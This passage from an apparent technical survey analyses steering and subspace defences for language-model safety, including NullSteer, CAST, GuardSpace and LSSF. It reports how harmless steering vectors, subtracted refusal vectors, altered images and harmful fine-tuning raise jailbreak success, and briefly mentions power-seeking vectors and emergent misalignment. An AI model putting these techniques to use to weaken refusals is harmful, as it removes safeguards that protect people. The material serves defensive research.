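A penalty could also replace the hard cut-off. The regression could use all directions and include harmless prompts with a target shift of zero. Weighting those prompts more heavily would bring the solution closer to the null-space constraint, while equal weights would make it similar to Fisher's regression of class labels on measurements. Comparing this version with AlphaSteer would show whether discarding the large directions works better than ordinary discriminant analysis.

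None of these versions protects a kind of harmless prompt that is missing from H_b. A question about how to kill a computer process may activate some of the same directions as a question about killing a person. If the harmless sample contains only ordinary requests, these directions may pass through P, and the model may refuse the harmless question.

### NullSteer against image attacks

Zhu and colleagues tested NullSteer on images that an attacker had altered to weaken the model's refusals. They limited the change to each pixel to 16, 32 or 64 steps out of 255, and also ran the attack without a limit. They used 110 harmful prompts to test jailbreaks and, separately, 100 texts to test how toxic the model's continuations were.

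The table compares NullSteer with ASTRA, an earlier method that also adapts its steering to the input. MiniGPT-4 was tested against the unlimited attack, and the other two models were tested against changes of up to 32 steps.

| Model | Attack success, ASTRA | Attack success, NullSteer | Toxicity, ASTRA | Toxicity, NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.09% | 7.32% | 4.48% | 2.89% |
| Qwen2-VL | 5.00% | 4.55% | 5.45% | 3.51% |
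| LLaVA-v1.5 | 10.91% | 8.75% | 34.76% | 31.82% |

NullSteer did better in every row, but the differences in attack success amount to at most about two of the 110 prompts. Both methods did far better than ECSO, a defence that converts suspicious images into text, under which 37.27% of attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded. Most of the protection therefore doesn't depend on the null space. The null-space constraint is mainly meant to preserve ability on harmless inputs, and Zhu and colleagues report performance comparable to the original models on general benchmarks.

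NullSteer also has a third term in its regression, whose stated purpose is to suppress harmful directions. For each harmful input, the researchers hide the most influential visual tokens and record how the activation changes. They collect these differences, the original activation minus the masked one, in a matrix V and add

β‖MPH_m − V‖²

to the quantity they minimise. As printed, this term does the opposite of what they intend. Minimising it makes the shift more like V, so the method would add the harmful component a second time. Pushing the activations away from it would require −V as the target.

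The published solution doesn't quite match the objective either. With X = PH_m, setting the derivative to zero gives

M = (R + βV)Xᵀ[(1 + β)XXᵀ + γP]⁺,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix has none. The paper instead has XXᵀ + (γ + β)P inside the brackets. Both formulas still leave the harmless sample unchanged if P is an exact null-space projection, because that property doesn't depend on M. But they produce different shifts for harmful prompts, so the attack results can't show whether the third term helps without a test that removes it or reverses its sign.

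## Can the part of a steering vector that weakens safety be removed alone?

The defences so far start with a vector meant to make a model safer. Developers also steer models for other reasons, such as making answers shorter or better formatted, and these vectors can weaken refusals as a side effect. If one part of such a vector causes this effect, a designer might be able to project it out and keep the rest.

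### How harmless steering weakens refusals

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built two vectors entirely from harmless data. One makes the model more willing to comply, and the other makes it write in the JSON data format. They gave three chat models 400 harmful requests without jailbreaks. In Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 0% but raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 2% to 38.5%. In Llama 2 7B, the JSON vector raised that share from 0% to 11.5%, although formatting has nothing to do with safety.

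Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses when a score wᵀh, computed from its activations h, exceeds a threshold. Adding αv to the activations changes every prompt's score by αwᵀv. If wᵀv is negative, some harmful prompts drop below the threshold, so the model no longer refuses them. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the predicted probabilities most in the first few tokens of an answer, where a model usually begins either to refuse or to comply.

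Ordinary safety tests can miss the ways steering weakens a model's safety. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to reduce false refusals. The models still refused plain harmful requests and largely kept their general abilities, but jailbreaks succeeded much more often. This happened even with methods designed to protect correct refusals, including one that computes separate directions for false and correct refusals, then projects the correct-refusal direction out of the false-refusal direction.

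### Removing the refusal direction is not enough

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

The cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction predicted these changes well. For one kind of jailbreak, it explained at least 85% of the variance between vectors in every model except the smallest. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, each unit of the steering multiplier raised attack success by about 18 more points when the cosine was 0.1 lower.

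But projecting the refusal direction out of the vectors reduced the average change in attack success by only 15–25% in the five larger models. A linear approximation shows how a good predictor can be a poor thing to remove. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and let g be the gradient of the model's tendency to refuse. Steering with v changes that tendency by about

gᵀv = (gᵀr)(rᵀv) + gᵀ(v − rrᵀv).

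Projecting out r removes only the first term. If the second term tends to be large whenever the first is, the cosine with r will predict the total effect even though most of it comes from the second term. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the remaining effect: refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may recreate the removed component.

### How CAST learns what to remove

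CAST, short for Constrained Ablation for Safe STeering, is the method by Li and Kasneci mentioned in the first section. (An older method, conditional activation steering, has the same abbreviation.) Instead of computing a direction from activations, CAST searches for one whose removal has the desired effect on the model's output. For a candidate direction r̂ of length one, the edited vector is

v* = c(v − r̂r̂ᵀv),

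where the number c restores the original length of v. The search then solves a constrained problem:

minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε₁ and L_false ≤ ε₂.

L_safety measures refusals lost on harmful prompts, L_effect measures how far the edited vector's effect departs from the original vector's, and L_false measures refusals added on harmless prompts. The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ set the limits.

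Counting refusals would not give a gradient to follow, so CAST uses the probabilities of tokens typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". It compares two models' probabilities p and q with

D(p, q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over the refusal tokens s. In L_safety, p comes from the unsteered model and q from the model steered with v*. Suppose there is one refusal token, with an unsteered probability of 0.8. If steering lowers it to 0.4, D is 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, D is −0.09, so the search favours vectors that make the model refuse harmful requests more than it did before steering.

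L_false swaps the two models, so extra refusals on harmless prompts increase it. L_effect compares the edited and original vectors on prompts about the intended behaviour, using the probabilities of all tokens.

Li and Kasneci combine the three losses into one expression:

L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂(L_false − ε₂).

The search lowers this by gradient descent on r̂. After each step, it also updates the two multipliers, which set the weight of each limit:

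λ₁ ← max(0, λ₁ + η(L_effect − ε₁)), and likewise for λ₂.

If the edited vector breaks a limit, that limit's multiplier grows until the penalty for the violation outweighs the safety gain. If the vector is well within the limit, the multiplier shrinks and safety gets more weight. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, λ₁ starts at 0.4, the step size η is 0.25 and the limit ε₁ is 0.003. An effect loss of 0.043 exceeds that limit by 0.04, so it would raise λ₁ by 0.25 × 0.04, to 0.41.

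The tolerance for false refusals, ε₂, is zero. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the search exceeded this limit at first and took about 150 steps to get back within it. The problem isn't convex, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the best direction or to meet the limits exactly.

### What CAST achieved

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were not used to train CAST. The table shows average attack success.

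| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

In the smaller Qwen model, removing the refusal direction undid only 1.4 of the 10.5 points that steering had added. This direction was the wrong one to remove, even though it is computed from harm labels, which the SVD doesn't use. CAST also needs labelled prompts, but it evaluates each candidate by the model's behaviour after the edit. Effect on behaviour is therefore a third criterion, alongside reconstruction and discrimination. The comparison didn't include an LDA direction, but LDA also doesn't account for how later layers respond.

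CAST kept most of the intended effect. Averaged over both steering directions, the edited vectors changed the behaviour scores 105% as much as the originals in the smaller Qwen model, 113% in Llama and 88% in the larger Qwen model. False refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous were at most 3.2 points higher than without steering.

The protection weakened under stronger steering. At 1.5 times the usual strength, the original corrigibility vector raised the success rate of one kind of jailbreak against Llama by 47.2 points, and the edited vector still raised it by 12.5 points.

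### Does CAST only remove something?

CAST's formula can add a component to the steering vector as well as remove one. Take v = (1, 0) and r̂ = (0.6, −0.8). Projecting out r̂ gives (0.64, 0.48), and restoring the length gives (0.8, 0.6). If the second axis makes the model refuse, the edited vector pushes towards refusal, which v did not do.

The right choice of r̂ can turn v into any vector of the same length that is less than 90 degrees away. To reach such a vector u, we choose r̂ in the direction of the part of v perpendicular to u. Projecting out that part leaves the projection of v onto u, and restoring the original length gives u.

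This may explain how CAST reduced attack success on both Qwen models to below the unsteered level. Deleting a harmful part of the original vector could do this only if the rest of the vector already increased refusals, while turning the vector towards refusal could do it even if the rest did not. Comparing the components of v and v* along several known refusal directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

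The same geometry changes how to interpret a test in which Li and Kasneci projected more dimensions out of the power-seeking vector in the smaller Qwen model. The table shows changes from the unsteered model. The steering effect is a change on a ten-point scale, and the other values are in percentage points.

| Dimensions removed | Attack success | Steering effect | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
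| 0 (original vector) | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 |

Removing one dimension from the steering vector kept the whole steering effect. Removing a second lowered attack success a little further but cut the steering effect by more than half, and removing four or eight brought no consistent improvement. Li and Kasneci conclude that larger subspaces also remove parts of the vector that produce the intended behaviour.

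However, a larger subspace doesn't make any new vectors available to the search. Projecting a subspace of any dimension out of v leaves either zero or a vector less than 90 degrees from v, and removing a single direction can produce the same result. The best possible result is therefore the same in every row, so the differences must come from where each search stopped or from noise in the evaluation. The test supports using one dimension because it's simpler and worked well, but it can't show that the damage occupies only one dimension.

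The number of dimensions would matter if one subspace had to correct many steering vectors. The directions that CAST learned for the three behaviours had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84, so they were related but not interchangeable. Li and Kasneci averaged them and projected the average out of a sycophancy vector that had not been used to learn them. This reduced the increase in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7. A direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

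### Separable or entangled?

Li and Kasneci describe the damage as a separable component of the steering vector, and their paper is listed at the ICML machine-learning conference as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*. But after a test on the corrigibility vector in Llama, in which they removed the limits on the search, they also write that this component is "tightly entangled" with what produces the steering effect and appropriate refusals. The units are the same as in the previous table.

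| Version | Attack success | Steering effect | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| CAST | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without either limit, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended behaviour reversed, partly because the model refused to answer most of the questions used to measure that behaviour. Attack success fell by only 2.3 points more than with CAST. The search had probably found a general refusal vector, since removing only a harmful part would be unlikely to make the model refuse so much more than it does without steering.

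Another experiment favours separability, since most of the safety gain came with little loss of steering effect. The researchers varied the tolerance for lost effect, ε₁, for the power-seeking vector in the larger Qwen model. At the strictest setting, attack success fell from 9.9 points above the unsteered level to 2.7 below it, while the steering effect fell only from 1.64 to 1.52. Loosening the tolerance tenfold lowered attack success by another 1.3 points but reduced the effect to 0.65.

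It is fair to call the harmful part "separable" if that means a nearby vector can have almost the same intended effect with much less damage. The test without limits doesn't fit the stronger claim that the original vector contains a harmful part which a designer could identify by looking only for harm. CAST finds a good compromise because its objective specifies both what to preserve and what to repair.

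### Removing one behaviour's subspace changes others

CAST edits only the steering vector. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, instead projected subspaces out of the activations. They wrote requests in five categories that models often refuse, including copyright violations, sexual content and deception. Each request had two versions, one with an instruction to comply and one with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. For each category, they centred the activation differences between the two versions, applied an SVD and kept two directions.

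They then projected out one category's subspace and measured how much the model's log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY" changed in every category. Overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, so it is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones.

| Model | Change in same category | Average change in other categories | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
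| Llama 3 8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.33 |

The side effects were more than 90% as large as the effect on the category itself. They were also substantial, since a change of 3.71 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 41. Gemma had the least overlap between its subspaces but the largest side effects, so overlap alone was a poor guide to the size of the side effects. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the correlation between overlap and side effects was about 0.35, so overlap accounted for about 12% of the variance in side effects.

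The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma, removing the subspace for deception strongly affected refusals of sexual content, but removing the subspace for sexual content had little effect on deception. Side effects tended to be larger when the removed subspace was close to the "decision subspace", the directions most correlated with whether the model refuses or complies.

Part of this pattern comes from how Sharma and colleagues measured overlap. They removed the decision subspace before calculating overlap, because otherwise all the categories looked alike. But the subspaces they projected out of the activations still contained the decision directions. If those shared directions caused most of the side effects, we would expect the remaining overlap to predict little. The main comparison also covers several kinds of refusal, and it is less surprising for removing one kind to affect another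 than it would be for removing refusal to affect, say, writing style.

A designer who projects out a subspace for one kind of harm should therefore check whether the model still refuses requests involving all the other kinds. Measuring the angle between two subspaces can't replace that check.

### Directions to which the output is most sensitive

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, use the model's response to small changes in a steering vector to look for the part that weakens safety. They choose a token that signals the intended behaviour at the start of an answer, such as "I" for a refusal beginning "I can't". The loss is the negative log-probability of that token. They then compute the Hessian of the average loss with respect to the steering vector. This matrix of second derivatives describes how sharply the loss curves along each direction.

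The Hessian's main term is usually

α² E[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J],

where p contains the next-token probabilities and J describes how the model's raw token scores respond to the activations. This term doesn't depend on which token was chosen. It ranks directions by how strongly a small movement along them changes the model's predictions, so its top eigenvectors form a low-rank subspace based on output rather than on the variance of activations.

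Azizi and colleagues project the top 15 of these "sharp" directions out of the steering vector. These directions account for only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so removing them turns it by at most 13 degrees. Removing them still made a large difference to vectors meant to strengthen refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused, and the ranges cover the layers tested.

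| Model | No steering | Original vector | Sharp directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The original vectors had the opposite of their intended effect, perhaps partly because they came from only 20 pairs of examples. Each refusal rate is based on 50 answers, but the changes in Qwen are far too large to be due to chance.

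An SVD of activations would not have found these directions. The top 15 principal components and the top 15 sharp directions were about as unrelated as two random subspaces, with an average cosine of 0.077. A filter that keeps 95% of a vector's squared length could therefore keep all of the sharp part or none of it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that the most sensitive directions produced nearly all of a vector's effect. But Gao and colleagues measured how much the vector pushed the model towards answer labels, whereas Azizi and colleagues judged whole answers. A direction can strongly affect the next token and still disrupt the intended behaviour in a longer answer.

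Removing the sharp directions doesn't by itself make a vector safe. When Azizi and colleagues subtracted the refusal vectors to jailbreak the models, the edited vectors worked better than the originals. The share of harmful requests not refused rose from 68% with the original vectors to 80% with the edited ones in Qwen, and from 33% to 40% in Llama. The edit made the vectors better at both strengthening and weakening refusal.

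## Is safety too entangled with general ability for any low-rank projection?

CAST searches for a good edit to one steering vector at a time. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the more ambitious idea that a model has a single low-dimensional subspace for safety that a developer could find once and then protect. They found no such subspace and concluded that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning. Most of their experiments concern the model's weights, because several defences against harmful fine-tuning look for safety subspaces there.

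### Projecting changes to the weights

Safety training changes each of a model's weight matrices. Ponkshe and colleagues applied an SVD without centring to the change in each matrix and kept the top k output-side directions as the columns of U. Training changed the matrix's output most along these directions. They did this for the developers' alignment training and for a narrower safety training on answers labelled safe in BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset.

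They then fine-tuned the models again on 20,000 mathematics problems (useful), 4,000 unsafe BeaverTails answers (harmful), or a mixture with 20% harmful data. Each run produced a further weight change T, and they added back either the part inside the subspace, UUᵀT, or the part outside it, T − UUᵀT. If the subspace were specific to safety, the part inside should matter much more for harmful updates than for useful ones.

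One control replaced the top directions with k randomly chosen singular vectors of the safety change, and another replaced them with the top singular vectors of a random matrix. The experiments covered Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, measured usefulness.

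The table shows two of the aligned models, with k set to a quarter of the maximum. The harm scores come from the harmful updates, and the accuracies come from the useful ones.

| Part of the update kept | Harm, Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, Llama 2 7B | Harm, Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 | 20% | 2.80 | 13% |
| Random directions | 1.91 | 23% | 3.05–3.11 | 16–17% |
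| Top directions | 2.34 | 24% | 3.29 | 21% |
| All | 3.41 | 30% | 4.07 | 36% |

All three subspaces kept about the same share of the update's squared length, but the top directions kept more of its effect. In the smaller model, the top directions did so for both kinds of update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly influence behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

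The evidence for this symmetry is weaker in the larger models. In Llama 2 7B, the top directions raised the harm score by 0.43 more than random directions did. They raised accuracy by only one percentage point more, which is within the sampling error of a test with about 1,300 questions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the top directions raised harm more than random directions did but raised accuracy slightly less. The top directions may therefore matter somewhat more for harmful updates in these models.

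If so, removing them should reduce harm more than usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this on the mixed updates and report the opposite. Usefulness fell faster than with random directions, while harm fell at a similar rate. (Their table captions for this test describe keeping the directions instead of removing them, so the exact figures are hard to interpret.) They found similar patterns when they projected one layer at a time, and in a model safety-trained with direct preference optimisation.

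These subspaces are also much larger than those in steering defences. A quarter of the directions in Llama 2 7B is about 1,000, whereas SafeSteer uses five. With 1% of the directions, or about 40, the projected updates had almost no effect, whichever directions the researchers kept, so the experiment provides little evidence about very small subspaces.

### Overlap between activations

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace in the activations. They ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets through their models: mathematics problems, harmful BeaverTails prompts, and prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset. At each layer, they recorded the activation at the last generated token and applied an SVD to each dataset's activations separately. They kept the smallest number of directions that covered a chosen share η of the activations' squared length.

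If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the directions kept for two datasets, with k₁ and k₂ columns, their measure of overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

When both subspaces have the same dimension, this is the average squared cosine that Sharma and colleagues used. When their dimensions differ, it is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional stream have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d.

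The subspaces for every pair of datasets overlapped more than random subspaces would. The two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems, and in some models they overlapped less. Replacing the mathematics problems with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset gave a similar result in the one model tested. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful prompts don't activate a distinct linear region, and conclude that safety is "not linearly separable".

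### Can classes overlap completely and still be separable?

In the earlier example, the harmful activations are at (6, 1) and (−6, 1) and the harmless ones are at (6, −1) and (−6, −1), so the second coordinate separates the classes perfectly. But both classes have the second-moment matrix diag(36, 1), so an SVD returns the same directions for each, and the overlap between their subspaces is 1 at every η.

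The measure compares the axes along which activations lie and ignores where each class sits on those axes, so it would miss the difference even if the second axis had most of the squared length. The classes' top directions can also have zero overlap when no straight line separates the classes, as when harmful activations are at (6, 0) and (−6, 0) and harmless ones are at (0, 6) and (0, −6).

In a real model, a good detector could also lie entirely outside the subspaces. Suppose the within-class variance along some direction of a 4,096-dimensional stream equals the average over all directions, and the class means are four standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, classifying prompts along this direction gets only 2% wrong. But the direction contains 0.12% of the total squared length, so an SVD that keeps 99% could easily leave it out.

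Averaging over many directions makes the measure even less sensitive. If each subspace has 100 dimensions, a direction that both harmful sets share and the mathematics problems lack raises the overlap by at most 0.01. Differences in topic or format between BeaverTails and ToxiGen could easily hide such a small increase. Because the SVD is uncentred, the measure may also mainly compare average activations at low values of η, and much of that average would be the same for any text.

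High overlap is therefore compatible with the accurate linear detection that Llorente-Saguer found. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning. A linear detector trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B still reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 1.00 when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The prompts were almost as separable in three base models without safety training (AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.94) as in their aligned counterparts (0.95 to 0.98). Vocabulary explains part of this, since a detector that only counted words reached about 0.84.

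Like the abliterated models, these models still represented harmfulness but no longer refused. This supports a narrower version of the entanglement claim, namely that a direction that detects harm may not be what makes the model safe.

Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap results count against subspaces chosen by squared length. If the top directions for harmful prompts are largely the top directions for ordinary prompts, projecting a steering vector onto them won't isolate harm, and projecting them out of the activations will probably damage general ability. The experiments don't test subspaces chosen by labels or by their effect on behaviour, such as an LDA direction or the directions CAST learns.

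In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues describe what they are arguing against more narrowly than in the conclusion. They accept that steering can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute that this control reveals a stable subspace that encodes only safety and that developers can edit without affecting other abilities.

Results for weights may not carry over to activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied narrow training that makes a model misbehave broadly. Projecting a "persona" subspace out of the weight gradients during training had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without it. Projecting the same subspace out of the activations prevented the broad misbehaviour, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task, scoring zero instead of 0.902. The two versions trained different sets of matrices, so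 the comparison isn't exact.

### Weighting the SVD by harmful prompts

An SVD of the weights alone does not account for which inputs the model receives. A weight matrix could respond strongly to a direction that harmful prompts never activate. Some defences therefore combine the weights with activations before applying the SVD.

GuardSpace, introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is a method for fine-tuning a model without losing its safety. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, BA. GuardSpace runs harmful prompts through the model, collects the inputs to W as the columns of X, and computes C = XXᵀ. It then applies an SVD to WC instead of W.

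This changes the problem that the Eckart–Young theorem solves. Instead of minimising ‖W − M‖ over matrices M of rank at most k, truncating the SVD of WC and multiplying the result by C⁻¹ minimises

‖(W − M)C‖.

Errors now count more along directions that harmful prompts activate strongly. The theorem still applies because multiplying by C reweights whole directions, not individual entries.

This weighted error differs from the error in the layer's output on harmful prompts, which is ‖(W − M)X‖. Let λ be the squared length of the inputs along an eigenvector of C. The output error weights squared errors along that eigenvector by λ, while GuardSpace's criterion weights them by λ². For example, let W = diag(3, 1) and C = diag(1, 4), and suppose we can keep only one axis.

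| Matrix that the SVD factorises | Singular value, first axis | Singular value, second axis | Axis kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 1 | First |
| WX | 3 | 2 | First |
| WC | 3 | 4 | Second |

Keeping the second axis leaves a squared output error of 9, while keeping the first leaves 4. GuardSpace's choice is optimal for its own criterion but not for preserving the output.

We can also change the matrix by adding label information to it. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) multiplies the difference between the harmful and harmless means by five and adds it to the activations before the SVD, so that it dominates the top singular values. The theorem still holds, but the subspace now contains the class difference because this step added it to the matrix.

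### What GuardSpace's experiments show

To test the weighted SVD, Zhang and colleagues discarded up to 1,024 of the smallest components of each matrix and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The attack success rate rose sharply with a plain SVD when they discarded many components, but stayed between 1.8% and 5.2% with the weighted version.

Weighting preserved refusals much better, but this doesn't show that safety has low rank. The smaller dimension of each matrix in a model the size of Llama 2 7B is at least 4,096, so discarding 1,024 components leaves at least three quarters of them. The matrix C also comes from harmful prompts alone, so the components that GuardSpace calls safety-relevant include everything the weights do on such prompts, such as processing grammar. The test doesn't measure general ability after truncation.

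GuardSpace keeps these components frozen and uses the 128 smallest ones to initialize the trainable matrices B and A. It also restricts training by replacing BA with BAP, where P projects onto the null space of C. Since PX = 0, the trained part has no effect on the harmful prompts in the sample. The next table shows what each part contributed when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems mixed with 10% harmful examples.

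| Version | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Weighted SVD only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides nearly all the protection. The weighted SVD adds little by itself, although it seems to help the model learn the task.

GuardSpace's projection could preserve both safety and accuracy, while Ponkshe and colleagues' projections reduced harm and usefulness together, probably in part because the two methods act on opposite sides of the weight change. For an input x, Ponkshe and colleagues replace Tx with UUᵀTx, or remove that part, which restricts the update's output for every prompt. GuardSpace uses BAPx, which restricts the inputs that the update affects. The model then processes harmful prompts with roughly the original weights, but can still use the update for mathematics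 problems. GuardSpace also applies its constraint during training, so the model can learn the task within it.

This method uses NullSteer's null-space idea but reverses the roles of the two classes. It has the same weaknesses, in that an exact null space may not exist and the sample has to be representative. With 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 4–6% once the sample exceeded about 220. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar constraint on weight updates and adds a separate one on activations.

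GuardSpace's results count against the view that no linear projection can protect safety without losing too much general ability. They don't establish a low-rank safety subspace, because P discards the main directions of harmful activations and keeps the rest. Comparing P with a random projector of the same rank would show how much of the benefit comes simply from restricting training.

### Restoring safety with LSSF

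LSSF (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) repairs a model after fine-tuning has weakened its safety. It starts with a "safety vector", the weights of a safe model minus those of a copy trained on harmful answers. Adding the whole vector to the fine-tuned model can restore refusals but also damage other abilities, so LSSF first projects the vector onto a subspace.

Zhou and colleagues find the subspace by choosing the matrix M of rank at most k that minimises ‖WX − MX‖, where X contains the inputs from 128 harmful prompts with safe refusals. This criterion, unlike GuardSpace's, is the layer's output error. The solution is M = UUᵀW, where the columns of U are the top k left singular vectors of WX. But they standardise each column of WX before applying the SVD, so the subspace they use is optimal for reconstructing the standardised outputs.

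The SVD ranks directions by the size of the outputs, whatever their cause, so the Eckart–Young theorem doesn't imply their claim that the best approximation must leave out whatever part of the safety vector harms general ability. They argue that this part can't be a principal component because it doesn't affect safety.

The experimental results are better than the argument. In one test, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, and the training greatly reduced its general ability. They then projected the weight change from this training and added it to the original model.

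| Version | Harmful requests refused | Instruction following | Difficult reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87% | 81.7 | 68.3 |
| After safety training | 98% | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| Original plus projected change | 98% | 81.9 | 68.5 |

The projected change had the same safety benefit on this test without the damage. If safety and general ability were inseparable in the weights, this shouldn't have been possible.

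It's less clear that the choice of subspace is what preserved general ability. Projection shrinks the weight change, and scaling down the full change might also have preserved that ability. Zhou and colleagues compared LSSF with DARE, which drops entries at random and enlarges the rest, but this doesn't test scaling down the full change. They also didn't try a random subspace of the same size.

LSSF has an easier task than the filters that Ponkshe and colleagues tested. Its safety vector already comes from comparing a safe model with an unsafe one, so the subspace only has to remove side effects. Those filters had to separate harmful changes from useful ones within a mixed update.

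### Choosing directions that matter only for safety

GuardSpace and LSSF build their subspaces without harmless prompts for comparison. Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, do include such prompts. They compute one subspace from a layer's outputs on harmful prompts and another from its outputs on ordinary instructions. Each singular vector uᵢ of the weight matrix then gets the score

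uᵢᵀΠₛuᵢ − uᵢᵀΠᵤuᵢ,

where Πₛ and Πᵤ are the projections onto the safety and utility subspaces. A vector that lies mostly inside both scores close to zero. The 128 vectors with the highest scores become the starting point for LoRA safety training.

The comparison between this choice and three others used ReFAT, an existing safety-training method, on Llama 3 8B. Attack success is the average over plain requests and six jailbreak methods.

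| Singular vectors chosen by | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety minus utility | 9.7% | 82.2 |
| Safety alone | 10.6% | 81.3 |
| Largest singular value | 10.5% | 81.4 |
| Random choice | 10.6% | 80.9 |

Choosing by safety alone or by singular value protected the model no better than choosing at random. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that prominent directions aren't specific to safety. Subtracting utility helped a little, but the 0.9-point difference is about 13 of 1,400 attacks and could be due to chance. With another training method, CAT, the advantage was more than five points. However, the rows for random choice and largest singular value show identical success rates for all seven kinds of attack, which suggests a copying error.

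Low overlap with the model's main weight directions isn't enough to show that a safety update leaves general ability unchanged. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that LoRA safety training changed weights along directions nearly perpendicular to the main ones, with similarities typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and a model's abilities may also depend on directions with small singular values.

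Another option is to use the SVD only to choose coordinates, then protect the ones that most affect behaviour. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, rotate the weights into the singular directions of activations from harmful prompts with refusals. They then freeze the 10% of rotated weights to which the loss on safe answers is most sensitive. In Llama 2 7B, the average attack success rate was 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0% with 10% of the original weights frozen by the same rule, and 14.7% with 10% of the rotated weights frozen. Freezing half of the original weights still left it at 18.4%. The rotation evidently concentrates safety-relevant effects in fewer weights, but the method uses gradients, not singular values, to find them.
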